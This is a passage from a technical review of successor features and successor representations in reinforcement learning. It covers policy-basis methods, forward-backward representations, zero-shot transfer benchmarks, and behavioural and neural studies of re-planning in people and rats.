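Barreto and colleagues suggest storing a new policy only if its weights are far enough from those of every stored policy, and replacing the nearest one when memory is full. This is sensible when the weights change gradually. But with one feature per square and a single goal, every new goal is equally far from all the others, so distance doesn't show whether a new policy is useful or redundant.

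Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, show that one policy per feature can be enough if the policies are well chosen. In a grid with red and green items, the usual approach is to train one policy to collect red items and another to collect green ones, with no reward or penalty for the other colour. The red policy therefore does not learn to avoid green items on its way. If green items later become harmful, neither stored policy collects red items while avoiding green ones. Alver and Precup instead train each policy with a reward for its own colour and a penalty for the other.

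They tested both pairs of policies on 17 tasks in a 10 by 10 grid. The usual pair failed when one colour was good and the other bad, while their pair did well on all the tasks. With accurate predictions for the right two policies, adding up to three more neither helped nor did the kind of harm that Madarasz found.

Alver and Precup's proof requires deterministic moves and features that the agent can collect independently of one another. Food boxes at the ends of separate arms can be collected independently, but the squares of a corridor can't, because the agent has to cross square 2 to get from one end to the other. The proof also covers only undiscounted total reward. An agent that takes a long detour to its goal scores as well as one that goes straight there, so the result doesn't guarantee short routes.

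A more demanding approach is to store a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every choice of weights. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) describes a method that builds such a set one policy at a time. The value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the weights, so a graph of the best stored policy's value at each choice of weights is made of flat pieces that meet at corners. The largest shortfall from the best achievable value is always at a corner, so the agent only needs to check the corners and train a new policy where it finds a shortfall.

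Suppose the agent starts on square 2 of the corridor, with a reward of x on square 1 and 1 − x on square 3. Always moving left earns x and always moving right earns 1 − x, so the corner is at x = 0.5, where both earn 0.5. No policy can do better there, so the two policies form a complete set. If square 2 can also hold a reward, the set must include a third policy that keeps returning to the middle. Generalized policy improvement already produced that behaviour from the first two policies, so a coverage set can contain more policies than the agent needs.

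Coverage sets can also grow very large, often exponentially with the number of features. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of stored policies by letting the agent combine them more freely. Their method uses an option keyboard, a learned rule that picks a different set of weights in each state. The agent then takes the action that generalized policy improvement would choose for those weights. In the hallway example, the keyboard could pick weights that favour the eastward policy as far as the passage and the northward one after that.

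The method adds a policy only when it finds a task that the keyboard can't solve with the existing policies. Alegre and colleagues prove that the result is optimal for every linear reward and never needs more policies than a coverage set. In a simulated mining task with three features, two or three policies gave nearly optimal results. They also had a robot arm carry a block to a target, with the distances to two, four, six or eight possible targets as features. The new method's lead over the 2022 method grew with the number of targets, even though the new method used half of its experience to train the keyboard. This training is a drawback because the agent has to practise combining its policies before the goal moves.

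Storing whole policies is hard to justify for a single goal that could be on any square. In a 10 by 10 grid with four actions, one successor matrix with a row for each pair of square and action has 40,000 entries, so storing one for the best policy to reach each square takes 4 million. A goal-conditioned Q-table covers the same goals with 40,000. Stored policies are more useful when a few of them can serve many combinations of rewards, as in the four rooms. When they can't, a common alternative is to train one network that takes the weights on the rewards as an input. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as more scalable.

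## One learned representation for every goal

A robot that navigates by camera has to learn features from its images because it has no list of squares from which to build a successor matrix. If each image had its own row, the robot would hardly ever use the same row twice, since two images taken at almost the same spot can differ in thousands of pixels. The robot also can't store a separate policy for every possible goal, so recent methods train one network that takes a description of the task as an input.

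### Features from camera images

Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016) built an early deep version in *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*. Their neural network turns each image into a list of features. One branch predicts the immediate reward as a weighted sum of the features, another predicts the successor features of each action, and a third redraws the image from the features. Redrawing helps because most places in a maze give the same reward, so learning to predict rewards does little to give different places different features.

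The network learned a small maze and a four-room map in the video game *Doom* about as well as DQN did. Kulkarni and colleagues then raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 3, and the agent corrected its value for the starting square by updating only the reward weights. But the goal stayed where it was and the best route didn't change, so this experiment didn't test re-planning.

Zhang, Springenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments*, changed both goals and mazes. Their robot had to find a traffic cone using images from its own sensors, without a map. Because successor features depend on the policy, their method retrains the whole network for each new task, starting from the network trained on the previous task. It also learns a linear map from the new features back to the old ones, so the agent can still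 do earlier tasks. They tested the method in simulation and on a real robot, a Robotino, and report that it substantially shortened learning after the first task, although the agent still had to relearn for each task rather than re-plan from stored predictions.

In *Visual Semantic Planning using Deep Successor Representations*, Zhu, Gordon and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to do tasks in simulated kitchens, such as putting a bowl in a microwave. Going to an object was a single built-in action, so these tasks didn't test whether the agent could find a new route.

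### Why features can collapse

To learn successor features, the agent moves its prediction ψ(s,a) towards φ(s) + γψ(s′,a′). If the network can change the features φ as well as the predictions, it can remove all the error by setting both to zero everywhere, which makes the predictions useless. In less extreme cases, the network gives many different places nearly the same features. Both are forms of representation collapse.

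Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) prevent this in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* by also training the network to predict rewards. Features that are zero everywhere can't predict a reward of 1 at the goal, so a complete collapse no longer gives the lowest error. The method needs no separate pretraining. It matched or outperformed earlier ways of learning successor features in two- and three-dimensional mazes and in simulated control problems, both on a single task and on a series of tasks.

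However, features learned by predicting rewards capture only the distinctions needed to predict past rewards. If the goal has always been on square 3 of the corridor, one feature with values (0, 0, 1) predicts every reward exactly, but it can't represent a goal on square 1. If the goal moves there, the agent has to learn a new feature and then new predictions for it, much as SimpleSF had to reorganize its features in Côté-Gauthier and colleagues' maze.

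### A policy for every task

One way to avoid this is to train on many tasks before the agent has any real goal. Universal successor features, which Diana Borsa and colleagues introduced in 2019, start from a fixed set of features and add a task vector z to the network's inputs. The task vector has one number per feature and stands for the reward φ(s)·z. The network's output ψ(s,a,z) predicts the features that the agent will meet if it takes action a and then follows the policy for that task:

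π_z(s) = argmaxₐ ψ(s,a,z)·z

In training, the agent repeatedly draws a task vector at random and a stored transition from s to s′, and moves ψ(s,a,z) towards

φ(s) + γψ(s′, π_z(s′), z)

This resembles SR-Dyna's replay rule, except that the network is trained on thousands of made-up rewards beforehand instead of replaying each time the goal moves. When the real reward appears, the agent fits z to it by regression and acts at once. Training without rewards and then acting on a new reward without further learning is called zero-shot reinforcement learning.

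The agent can also apply generalized policy improvement to the network's predictions for several task vectors. But someone still has to choose the features, or learn them with another method, before this training begins.

### The forward-backward factorization

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier's forward-backward representation, from 2021, learns the features and the predictions together. It consists of two networks, each of which outputs d numbers. The forward network F(s,a,z) describes where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for task z. The backward network B(s′) describes s′ as a place to arrive at. As Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, write it, the product of the two approximates the successor matrix of that policy:

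M_z(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that comes from state s′. The policy for task z is

π_z(s) = argmaxₐ F(s,a,z)·z

The agent also needs a rule for turning a reward into a task vector. Substituting the factorization into Q(s,a) = Σₛ′ M(s,a,s′) r(s′) gives

Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z) · Σₛ′ ρ(s′) B(s′) r(s′)

The sum on the right is simply the average of B(s′) r(s′) over the training data. If the agent uses this average as its task vector,

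z = average of B(s) r(s)

then F(s,a,z)·z is the action value of the policy π_z, and π_z always takes the action for which this value is highest. A policy that is greedy on its own exact action values is a best policy for that reward. This removes the policy dependence of a single stored matrix, because the predictions and the greedy actions now belong to the same policy.

For a single goal g, the reward is 1 at g and 0 elsewhere, so the average is ρ(g)B(g). The factor ρ(g) doesn't affect the route, and programs usually rescale z to a fixed length anyway. The agent can therefore use

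z = B(g)

A robot could re-plan by passing an image of the new goal through the backward network once, without regression or a record of past rewards.

### The same move with two different rows

Suppose each square in the corridor has its own entry in B, so that B(1) = (1, 0, 0), B(2) = (0, 1, 0) and B(3) = (0, 0, 1). If the training data contain equal numbers of visits to each square, ρ is ⅓ everywhere, so F is three times the corresponding row of the successor matrix.

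If the goal is on square 1, z points along (1, 0, 0) and the policy always goes left, so the row for a step left from square 3 is (0.5, 0.5, 1). If the goal is on square 3, z points along (0, 0, 1) and the policy turns back after the same step, so the row is (0, 0.5, 1.5). An ordinary successor matrix can hold only one of these rows at a time.

In this exact form, the method effectively stores a separate successor matrix for every task, which would take far too much space in a large maze. Using a small d reduces the space needed, as does using networks that can generalize to task vectors they haven't trained on.

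### Training without rewards

The training data are transitions collected without any reward. At each training step, the program draws a transition from s to s₊ under action a, a second state s′ from anywhere in the data, and a task vector z. It then adjusts the networks to reduce the average of

[F(s,a,z)·B(s′) − γF̄(s₊,π_z(s₊),z)·B̄(s′)]² − 2F(s,a,z)·B(s)

The bars mark older copies of the networks, which the program holds fixed during the update. The squared term is small when the predicted visits to s′ from s are gamma times the predicted visits from the next state. The last term raises the predicted visits to the agent's current state, and corresponds to the identity matrix in M = I + γTM. The expression comes from expanding the squared error in that equation and dropping terms that don't affect the update. As a result, the program doesn't have to estimate ρ or wait for two randomly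 drawn images to match.

The last part also rules out a complete collapse. If F and B are zero everywhere, the expression is zero, and small outputs from both networks that point the same way would make it negative. Partial collapse is still possible, for example if B is the same for every state. In practice, programs therefore include another term that keeps the d outputs of B uncorrelated and equal in size. This term also fixes the scale of B, since doubling B and halving F would leave their product unchanged.

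### Rank, data and error

The rank of the approximate matrix can't exceed d, the number of outputs, and d = 2 is too small for the corridor. If B(1) and B(3) point in different directions, B(2) must be a weighted sum of them. The predicted visits to square 2 are then a weighted sum of the predicted visits to squares 1 and 3, with the same weights whatever the agent does. An agent that stays on square 1 forever never visits square 2 or 3, so the weight on B(1) has to be 0. By the same argument, an agent that stays on square 3 forces the weight on B(3) to be 0. B(2) is therefore zero, so a goal on square 2 gives a task vector of zero, and all actions tie. A trained network would spread the error across the squares but couldn't remove it.

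Stojanovic and Proutiere suggest that a low-rank approximation may be reliable over short distances but less accurate over long ones. The approximation would then be weakest for the goal moves where a matrix learned under the old policy also fails.

A second limit is that the old route can still affect learning through the training data, even though it no longer does so through the policy. An agent that has only walked from square 1 to square 3 has no stored steps to the left. Training still includes such steps when selecting the best next action, and may select one because the network happens to overestimate its value.

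Uneven data can also distort the task vector. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) trained a forward-backward representation on a ring-shaped area, with most of the data near the inner edge. They used the averaging rule to convert several reward patterns into task vectors. These vectors represented blurred versions of the original rewards because the many samples near the inner edge dominated the average. A single known goal doesn't require this averaging, but B(g) can still be inaccurate if the data contain few visits to g.

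The last limit is approximation error. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound for successor features on the gap between the agent's values and the best possible ones. It is

3‖z‖/(1 − γ)

times the largest error in the predictions. With gamma at 0.99 and a task vector of length 1, that multiplies the error by 300.

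Errors are larger when the agent learns from images. Sun and colleagues compared two versions of HILP, which trains successor features on features reflecting how many steps separate two states. One version received a simulated walker's joint positions and speeds, and the other received images. Both predicted immediate rewards well, but the image version's predictions of long-run value followed the actual returns less closely. The features were therefore adequate, and the errors came from the long-run predictions built on them.

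Their remedy trains the image network separately, to predict the outcome of an action and to infer which action led from one image to the next. Together with a more flexible kind of policy, this raised the average score on four walker tasks from 238 to 453. The gain was much smaller on the tasks most like a moving goal, in which a robot arm reached for four different targets. The average there was 41, compared with 32 for HILP and 40 for an ordinary forward-backward representation.

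### Subgoals on long routes

In AntMaze, a standard test of long routes, a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze while controlling eight joints. Stojanovic and Proutiere trained several methods on the same stored trajectories, then tested each on five goals per maze without further learning. The strongest method they compared with their own was HIQL, a goal-conditioned method that chooses subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead. The table gives the percentage of successful trips, averaged over five training runs.

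| Maze | HIQL | HIQL without subgoals | Forward-backward | Forward-backward with subgoals | Switching method | Switching method without subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 93 | 73 | 47 | 50 | 87 | 70 |
| Large | 73 | 23 | 21 | 20 | 66 | 37 |
| Giant | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| With teleporters | 42 | 32 | 25 | 13 | 40 | 29 |

The switching method addresses the hallway problem, in which no stored policy reaches the goal alone but one followed by another does. Suppose the agent follows policy A until it first reaches a subgoal w, and then changes to policy B. Stojanovic and Proutiere prove that the value of this plan is

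V_A(s) + [M_A(s,w)/M_A(w,w)] × [V_B(w) − V_A(w)]

The fraction is the average discount for the trip to w, the same quantity used to rank the squares in the maze with side branches. If gamma is 0.5 and the passage entrance is three steps to the east, the fraction is 0.125 for the eastward policy. The eastward policy never reaches the goal, so both of its values are 0. If the northward policy is worth 0.5 at the entrance, the plan is worth 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625, whereas scoring the two policies separately gave 0 for every action.

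The formula needs only predictions the agent already has. One network learns to choose subgoals with a high value under this formula, and another learns to choose actions that lead to them. Stojanovic and Proutiere had to leave out the last term, V_A(w), when they trained the subgoal network in AntMaze, because such differences were hard to estimate accurately.

Subgoals account for only part of the improvement. Even without them, the switching method did better than the ordinary forward-backward representation in every maze. The switching method learns predictions for states instead of actions, and gives more weight to stored moves that turned out better than expected. Adding subgoals to the ordinary representation helped little or did harm. When Stojanovic and Proutiere kept those subgoals but replaced the network that chose the actions with the one from their own method, the success rate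 in the large maze rose by a relative 90%. The subgoals were useful, but the original agent couldn't reach them reliably.

### Correcting the task vector

Even if a network contains a good policy for the new goal, the averaging rule may not select it. ZOL, a method by Asadulaev and colleagues, starts from the task vector the rule gives and searches nearby for a better one. It uses only stored data and leaves the networks unchanged.

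To score a candidate z, ZOL estimates how much time its policy would spend in each state compared with the training data. The estimate is

(1 − γ) W_z·B(s)

where W_z is the average of F over the agent's starting states. For example, if the policy would spend 10% of its discounted time in a state that makes up 2% of the data, the ratio is 5. ZOL multiplies each stored reward by this ratio to estimate what the policy would earn. It then adjusts z to increase the estimate, with a penalty for moving far from the starting vector and another for extreme ratios.

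Asadulaev and colleagues tested this on a point that moves through a maze to one of four goals. They also tested LoLA, which improves z by trying policies in the environment. Each score is the total reward per trip, averaged over 100 trips.

| Goal | Forward-backward | LoLA | ZOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 890 | 931 | 905 |
| Top right | 773 | 807 | 817 |
| Bottom left | 819 | 804 | 831 |
| Bottom right | 165 | 182 | 225 |

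ZOL raised the average by about 5% over the plain averaging rule. The largest relative gain was for the bottom right goal, but the agent's score there was still far below its scores for the other three. The low score suggests the networks had not learned a good policy for that corner, in which case no choice of z could fix it.

The benefit disappeared in AntMaze. The plain rule had the higher success rate on three of the five training datasets and ZOL on the other two, and the differences were small compared with the variation between tests. On the large maze with ordinary navigation data, the plain rule succeeded 68% of the time and ZOL 63%.

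Stojanovic and Proutiere report a success rate of only 21% for a forward-backward representation on the large maze with the same kind of data. On the medium maze they report 47%, while Asadulaev and colleagues report 95%. This gap between the two papers' baseline results is larger than most of the improvements reported over the baseline. Neither paper gives a dependable figure for how often an agent using this representation reaches a moved goal.

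### Finding the new reward

The averaging rule assumes that the agent already has examples of the new reward, and researchers often supply many. For instance, *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) reveals the rewards of 5,120 randomly chosen states for each test task. An agent whose goal moves unannounced has no such examples and must find them.

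Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, use the trained policies themselves for the search. After every step, their agent fits a task vector ẑ to the rewards it has seen so far. It then chooses the task vector z that maximizes

ψ(s,z)·ẑ + √β × (uncertainty about the features in ψ(s,z))

The first term favours policies with a high estimated reward. The second favours policies that will visit features the agent has rarely seen. If each feature marks a group of squares, the uncertainty about a group falls as the agent visits it more. The second term generalises the bonus that led the corridor agent to its unchecked squares.

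In a 9 by 9 grid with nine features, the agent could follow the best policy after about 100 to 150 steps, despite noisy rewards. The timing depends partly on the settings, since Bagot and colleagues gradually reduced β from step 50 and set it to zero from step 150. The test rewards were also weighted sums of the nine features. If each feature marks a group of squares, every square in a group gives the same average reward, so the agent learns something wherever it goes. A single goal square gives no information until the agent steps on it, and nine group features couldn't represent it. If the goal moved a second time, the agent would have to discard its earlier observations, because the fit gives old and new rewards equal weight.

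### Which tasks to practise

The choice of task vectors during training also affects how well the agent handles a new goal. Most methods draw them uniformly from all directions. Bendib and colleagues show why this works badly when there are many features. Suppose the agent's policies differ along only one direction in feature space, with a variance of 1. For a random task vector of length 1 in d dimensions, the average variance of the policies' returns is 1/d, which is 0.02 with 50 features and 0.001 with 1,000. The policies then score nearly the same on most practice tasks, so the network has little to learn from.

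The new method creates a task vector by adding up the discounted features along a stretch of a stored trajectory and rescaling the total. The task then rewards the agent for going where that trajectory went, which is something it can actually do. This improved zero-shot performance by 20% on average across three simulated bodies. The method did better than uniform sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as well in the other two. With 750 or 1,000 features, agents trained on uniform tasks nearly failed on two of the bodies, while the new method remained fairly stable.

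None of these tests involved a maze. For a goal that moves from place to place, a simpler way to get realistic practice tasks is to use B(g) for states g drawn from the data. As with Bendib and colleagues' method, the drawback is that places that are rare in the data will rarely serve as practice goals.

### Robust successor features

All these methods assume that the agent's actions work as they did in training. *Robust Successor Features*, by Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), relaxes this assumption for a particular kind of change, in which the new transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known patterns. The agent receives the weights p for the transitions as well as the weights w for the rewards. It computes its action values as

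Q(s,a) = pᵀ τ(s,a,z,q) w

where τ is a learned table of predictions for a policy made for rewards z and transitions q.

The test used a 3 by 4 grid in which the agent sometimes slipped sideways. The agent trained with two slip probabilities and two costs per step, and was then tested on values between them. It was given the correct slip probability and step cost each time. It chose the best action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features trained on the same four combinations.

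The goal and the walls never moved in the experiment, so it tests protection only against a slippery floor and a changed penalty for walking. A new wall is a much harder case because the method's guarantee weakens as the transition probabilities differ more. The difference for one move is at most 2, which occurs when a certain outcome becomes impossible and another becomes certain. Blocking a reliable passage makes the difference this large, and the guarantee as weak as it can be, because a move that always led to the next square now always leaves the agent where it was.

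### When a simpler method is better

Direct goal-conditioned learning still performs better for a single goal in AntMaze. HIQL had the highest success rate in all four mazes, although the switching method came close in three of them. Both failed almost completely in the giant maze.

The case for a learned representation is even weaker in a small maze. In a 10 by 10 grid with four actions and d = 50, storing F as a table for each of the 100 possible goals would take 2 million numbers, compared with 40,000 for a goal-conditioned Q-table. A neural network needs fewer numbers but introduces errors. Bagot and colleagues acknowledge that their 9 by 9 grid is generally trivial to solve for any given reward, yet their trained network's policies were imperfect even there. A planner with a correct map finds the shortest route in such a grid without this training.

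The learned representation is more useful when there is no such map and the rewards take many forms. Stojanovic and Proutiere also placed rewards of different sizes in several regions of the large and giant mazes, so that the robot had to weigh nearby rewards against distant ones. Their switching method had the best average score on these tasks, using the same networks as for single goals. HIQL is built to reach one target at a time, so it cannot directly represent such a task.

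## Whether people and rats re-plan this way

Experimenters can look up what a simulated agent stores, but they have to use choices to infer what a person or rat stores. A model-based planner and a successor learner can both go straight to a moved goal, so seeing an animal do this doesn't show which method it used. Tasks where the successor matrix fails are therefore more useful for telling the two methods apart than tasks where it succeeds.

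### Changes that people see only near the end

The usual test has three phases. People first learn an environment from its starting point. They then start partway through it, where something has changed. Finally, they return to the starting point and choose. To choose correctly, they must combine two experiences that never occurred together.

The table shows whether each kind of learner should change its choice if it doesn't replay old experience between the phases. A model-free learner stores only values, as Q-learning does.

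| What changed | Model-free | Old-policy matrix | Random-walk matrix | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on a familiar route | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward off the usual routes | No | No | Usually | Yes |
| Transitions | No | No | No | Yes |

In 2017 Ida Momennejad, Evan Russek and colleagues published two experiments of this kind in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. In the first, 58 participants watched two sequences, 1→3→5, which ended with $10, and 2→4→6, which ended with $1. The second phase started from states 3 and 4, and either the two amounts swapped places (the reward condition) or the sequences swapped endings (the transition condition). Both changes made state 2 the better place to start. Geerts and colleagues later tested their Kalman filter on the same sequences, using the transition change.

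With gamma at 0.5, a successor learner's row for state 1 contains ¼ for state 5 and 0 for state 6, so the learner initially values state 1 at 2.5. It values state 2 at 0.25. The reward change swaps these values at once. After the transition change, the learner corrects its row for state 3, but its row for state 1 still has state 1 leading to state 5. The learner therefore still values state 1 at 2.5, when the correct value is 0.25. People made no choices along the way, so a habit of taking one route can't have distorted their predictions.

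A score of 0 meant that a person's preference between the two starting states had not changed, and 1 meant that it had completely reversed. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) reports averages of 0.52 after the reward change and 0.45 after the transition change. A pure planner would score 1 in both conditions, a model-free learner would score 0 in both, and a successor learner would score 1 after the reward change and 0 after the transition change. A mixture of planning and model-free learning would score the same in both, so the higher average after the reward change is the evidence for a successor representation.

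The gap is small. If each method contributed a fixed share to people's preferences, planning would account for 45% and the successor matrix for 7%. The other 48% would come from model-free learning, forgetting or noise.

A planner that learns rewards faster than transitions would also produce this gap, but it should adapt to a new reward equally well wherever it appears. The second experiment tested this by letting people choose their own paths and adding a condition in which the new reward lay off their usual routes. People did better when the change affected a familiar reward than in either of the other two conditions, as a successor matrix learned under the old policy predicts.

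### Off-route rewards in ten rooms

A much larger experiment from October 2026 confirmed the first of these differences but not the second. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested 520 people online, half of them high-risk drinkers, to see whether heavy drinkers rely more on successor representations. Half of each group searched a virtual apartment for cash, and the other half collected drinks in a virtual bar.

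Each environment had ten rooms in five stages. Two choices of door, one in the first room and one in the second stage, determined which of four equally long paths a person took. In the first four of the 24 learning trials, the program chose the doors so that everyone walked each path once. The next nine trials started in the third stage, where people discovered what had changed. Five test trials then started from the first room again, without feedback.

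Everyone went through five conditions, each in a different environment:

- A large reward replaced a small one.
- A large reward appeared in an empty room on the way to a small one.
- A large reward appeared in a room off the usual routes.
- The passages between the third and fourth stages changed.
- A new reward appeared but left the best path unchanged, as a control.

The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment gave the clearest results. They switched to the new best path about as reliably for an off-route reward as for a familiar one. After the passages changed, they switched no more often than they changed path by mistake in the control condition. Across all 520 people, the odds of a correct switch were about 25 times as high for a familiar reward that had grown, and about 20 times as high for an off-route reward, as when the passages had changed.

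An old-policy matrix can't easily explain the success with off-route rewards, because it predicts almost no visits to a room that the person has stopped entering. It could explain that success if people had often taken the worst path before settling on the best one. But Musial and colleagues found that the low-risk drinkers in the apartment task chose the worst path only about 1% of the time, and those who chose it more often didn't adapt any better.

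A random-walk matrix fits the pattern. Simulated agents with such a matrix succeeded in all three reward conditions and failed when the passages changed.

But people would have had to learn this matrix from four guided walks, one along each path, and the one-step temporal-difference rule is too slow for that. The simulated agent first learned the one-step transitions and then computed the matrix by inversion, but a person who could do this would already have a map to plan with. People might instead use an eligibility trace, a fading record of recently visited states that lets each new step update the rows for all of those states at once. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, point out that researchers have often assumed the one-step rule without testing it against such alternatives.

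The simulations also show that the behavioural test is less clear-cut than the table of predictions suggests. Agents that learned an old-policy matrix produced the expected pattern only under strong discounting (low gamma). When gamma was high, they failed after every kind of change, so a person who does the same could still be using a successor matrix. These agents also often failed to learn the best path in the first place, whereas only about 4% to 6% of people failed to learn it in any one condition, which is a further reason to doubt that people were using an ordinary old-policy matrix.

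Since all the paths were equally long, the task couldn't show whether people make the route errors that a random-walk matrix causes in mazes with side branches.

### A planner that is slow to relearn passages

The success with off-route rewards revives the explanation that the second experiment of 2017 was meant to exclude, that a planner learns new rewards quickly but new transitions slowly. Suppose a planner moves its estimate of a transition only 10% of the way toward what it observes on each visit. Each third-stage room came up three times after the change, so a planner that had been certain of the old passage would still give it a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%. If it moved its reward estimates 90% of the way each time, they would be almost exactly right after the same three visits. This planner would find the new rewards, on or off the usual routes, but miss the changed passages.

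Musial and colleagues fitted both explanations to people's choices, each combined with a model-free learner. They compared them by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls with better fit and rises with each adjustable setting. The best successor model averaged 125.8 and the planner 130.9.

This difference comes from the penalty for each setting. With 250 choices per person, each setting adds about 5.5 points, and the planner has four settings while the successor model has three. Without the penalty, the planner would be ahead by about 0.4 points, so the two models fit the choices about equally well, although the successor model is simpler.

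Two other results favour the successor model more directly. When Musial and colleagues simulated new choices from the fitted settings, the successor models came closer to people's poor performance after the passages changed. People also responded faster in that condition, at about 552 milliseconds per choice, against 599 to 616 after the three kinds of reward change. Musial and colleagues argue that a planner would have to work through the possible paths in every condition. The response times are weak evidence, though, because anyone who had missed the change could quickly repeat an old choice, however they had learned it.

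Musial and colleagues accept that their data can't distinguish slow planning from successor learning, and they suggest an experiment that might. People would get more trials with the changed passages, none starting from the first room. A slow planner would eventually correct its map and switch paths, but a successor learner would not, however many trials it had.

### Replay during rest

All these predictions assume that people learn only from what they are currently experiencing. With enough replay of past experience, even a Q-learner can pass every test. With only a little replay, a gap like the one found in 2017 can remain, as it did for SR-Dyna in simulated mazes.

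Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, looked for replay in the brains of 24 people. Participants played a thief who chose one of two rooms, then one of two places in that room to look for money. Later they started directly in those rooms, and in half of the rounds the amounts had changed so that the other room became the better choice. This phase included three 30-second rests.

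The starting point always had one kind of picture, either a face or a scene, and the two rooms had the other. If the start was a face, no faces appeared during the phase with the rests, so the researchers could treat face-like brain activity during a rest as a sign that the person was thinking back to the start. They ignored the first ten seconds of each rest to avoid picking up traces of the pictures people had just seen.

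People with more of this activity were more likely to change their first choice. The rank correlation was 0.54 when the best choice had changed and −0.13, not significantly different from zero, when it hadn't. Stronger brain responses to surprising rewards, in areas including the anterior cingulate cortex and the basal ganglia, were also associated with more replay and more re-planning. This matches prioritized sweeping, a method in which a program first replays the states that lead to a surprise.

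The study was small, and a correlation across people can't show that replay caused them to re-plan. The scanner detected only the kind of picture, not a sequence of remembered steps. Since the experiment changed only rewards, it can't distinguish replay that updates a successor matrix from replay that updates action values directly.

Replay also doesn't explain the 2026 results very well. Musial and colleagues argue that SR-Dyna should have had at least some success with the changed passages, but the low-risk drinkers in the apartment had almost none. This may be partly because they had less opportunity for replay. The scanner study put its rests in the phase where the rewards changed, while Musial and colleagues offered breaks between environments.

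### Remembering single episodes

Giallanza and colleagues reproduced the gap reported in 2017 with a model that stores each moment as a separate memory, consisting of the current state, the reward and a context. The context is a running blend of earlier states, weighted toward recent ones. The model has no successor matrix or transition table.

To evaluate a starting state, the model retrieves a matching memory, adds the remembered reward, and updates the context, which it uses to retrieve the next memory. It repeats these steps until the sequence ends. Retrieval is imperfect and old memories never disappear, so the model sometimes retrieves an outdated reward and only partly changes its preferences, even when the sequences stay the same.

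A transition change creates another problem. When the model starts from state 1 and reaches state 3, its context contains both states. The old memory of state 5 matches this context well because it formed when the sequence ran 1→3→5. The new memory of state 6 formed in sequences that started at state 3, so it matches only part of the context. The model therefore tends to recall the old ending.

In 58 simulated runs, one for each person in the experiment, the model scored 0.52 after the reward change, the same as people. After the transition change it scored 0.34, compared with 0.45 for people, so its gap was about two and a half times as large as theirs. A gap between the two conditions therefore doesn't have to come from a successor matrix. But the two ideas overlap, because the model's contexts also record which states tend to follow which over several steps, with a discount for distance.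 Giallanza and colleagues simulated only the first experiment, so the model's response to off-route rewards is still untested.

### Mixtures that change with the task

Most of these studies find a mixture of strategies. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, designed a task that measures people's reliance on successor predictions from trial to trial. People combined these predictions with model-based planning in proportions that differed from person to person. When Kahn and Daw changed the task so that long-run predictions were more or less suitable, people adjusted how much they relied on them.

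This may explain why people in the 2026 experiment planned so little when the passages changed. Musial and colleagues note that their test trials gave no feedback, so people never learned that their predictions were wrong. Their environments were also larger than those in the 2017 study, which made planning more work.

In the best-fitting mixture, the successor part also had a higher weight in the apartment (0.69) than in the bar (0.63), with model-free learning making up the rest. This shift was similar in both groups of drinkers. Musial and colleagues had expected the high-risk group to rely more on successor predictions, but it did not.

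### Rats and people in a changing maze

The most direct comparison for rats comes from de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*. Nine rats ran in a real maze made of a 10 by 10 grid of removable squares, and 18 people explored a virtual copy through a headset. The goal was hidden and never moved. Once training on the full grid was finished, the researchers removed sections to block the direct route to the goal. They ran ten trials in each of 25 layouts, with a different starting place for each trial in a layout and a limit of 45 seconds per trial.

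In this experiment, the maze layout changed while the goal stayed in place. A successor agent could therefore never benefit from replacing its reward vector, and each new layout made its successor matrix partly wrong.

De Cothi and colleagues compared three simulated agents: a model-free learner, a model-based planner and one that used a successor representation. They made each agent follow the paths that the people and rats had taken, and calculated how likely it would have been to make the same moves. The successor agent was the most likely to make them on 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. The model-free learner fitted worst overall.

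When the agents chose their own moves, the planner reached the goal most often. It did better than people on the first five trials in a layout, and better than rats throughout. The successor agent at first made mistakes like those of the model-free agent, but learned to avoid dead ends after a few trials. Its better fit to people and rats therefore reflects their mistakes as well as their successes.

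The choice of planner for the comparison therefore matters. The one tested searched for the best route in its learned map, and none of the three agents was a planner that looked only a few steps ahead or sometimes misremembered the map. People and rats who planned imperfectly might also have looked more like the successor agent than like this planner. The models also left out other things that matter to a rat, such as finding a safe place to groom, which De Cothi and colleagues suggest may be why all the models fitted rats less well than people.

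People's paths were closer to the planner's on the first five trials in each layout and closer to the successor agent's on the last five. Perhaps people plan in an unfamiliar maze and rely on stored predictions once they know it. But the later trials also had longer and more complicated routes, so either experience or difficulty could explain the change.

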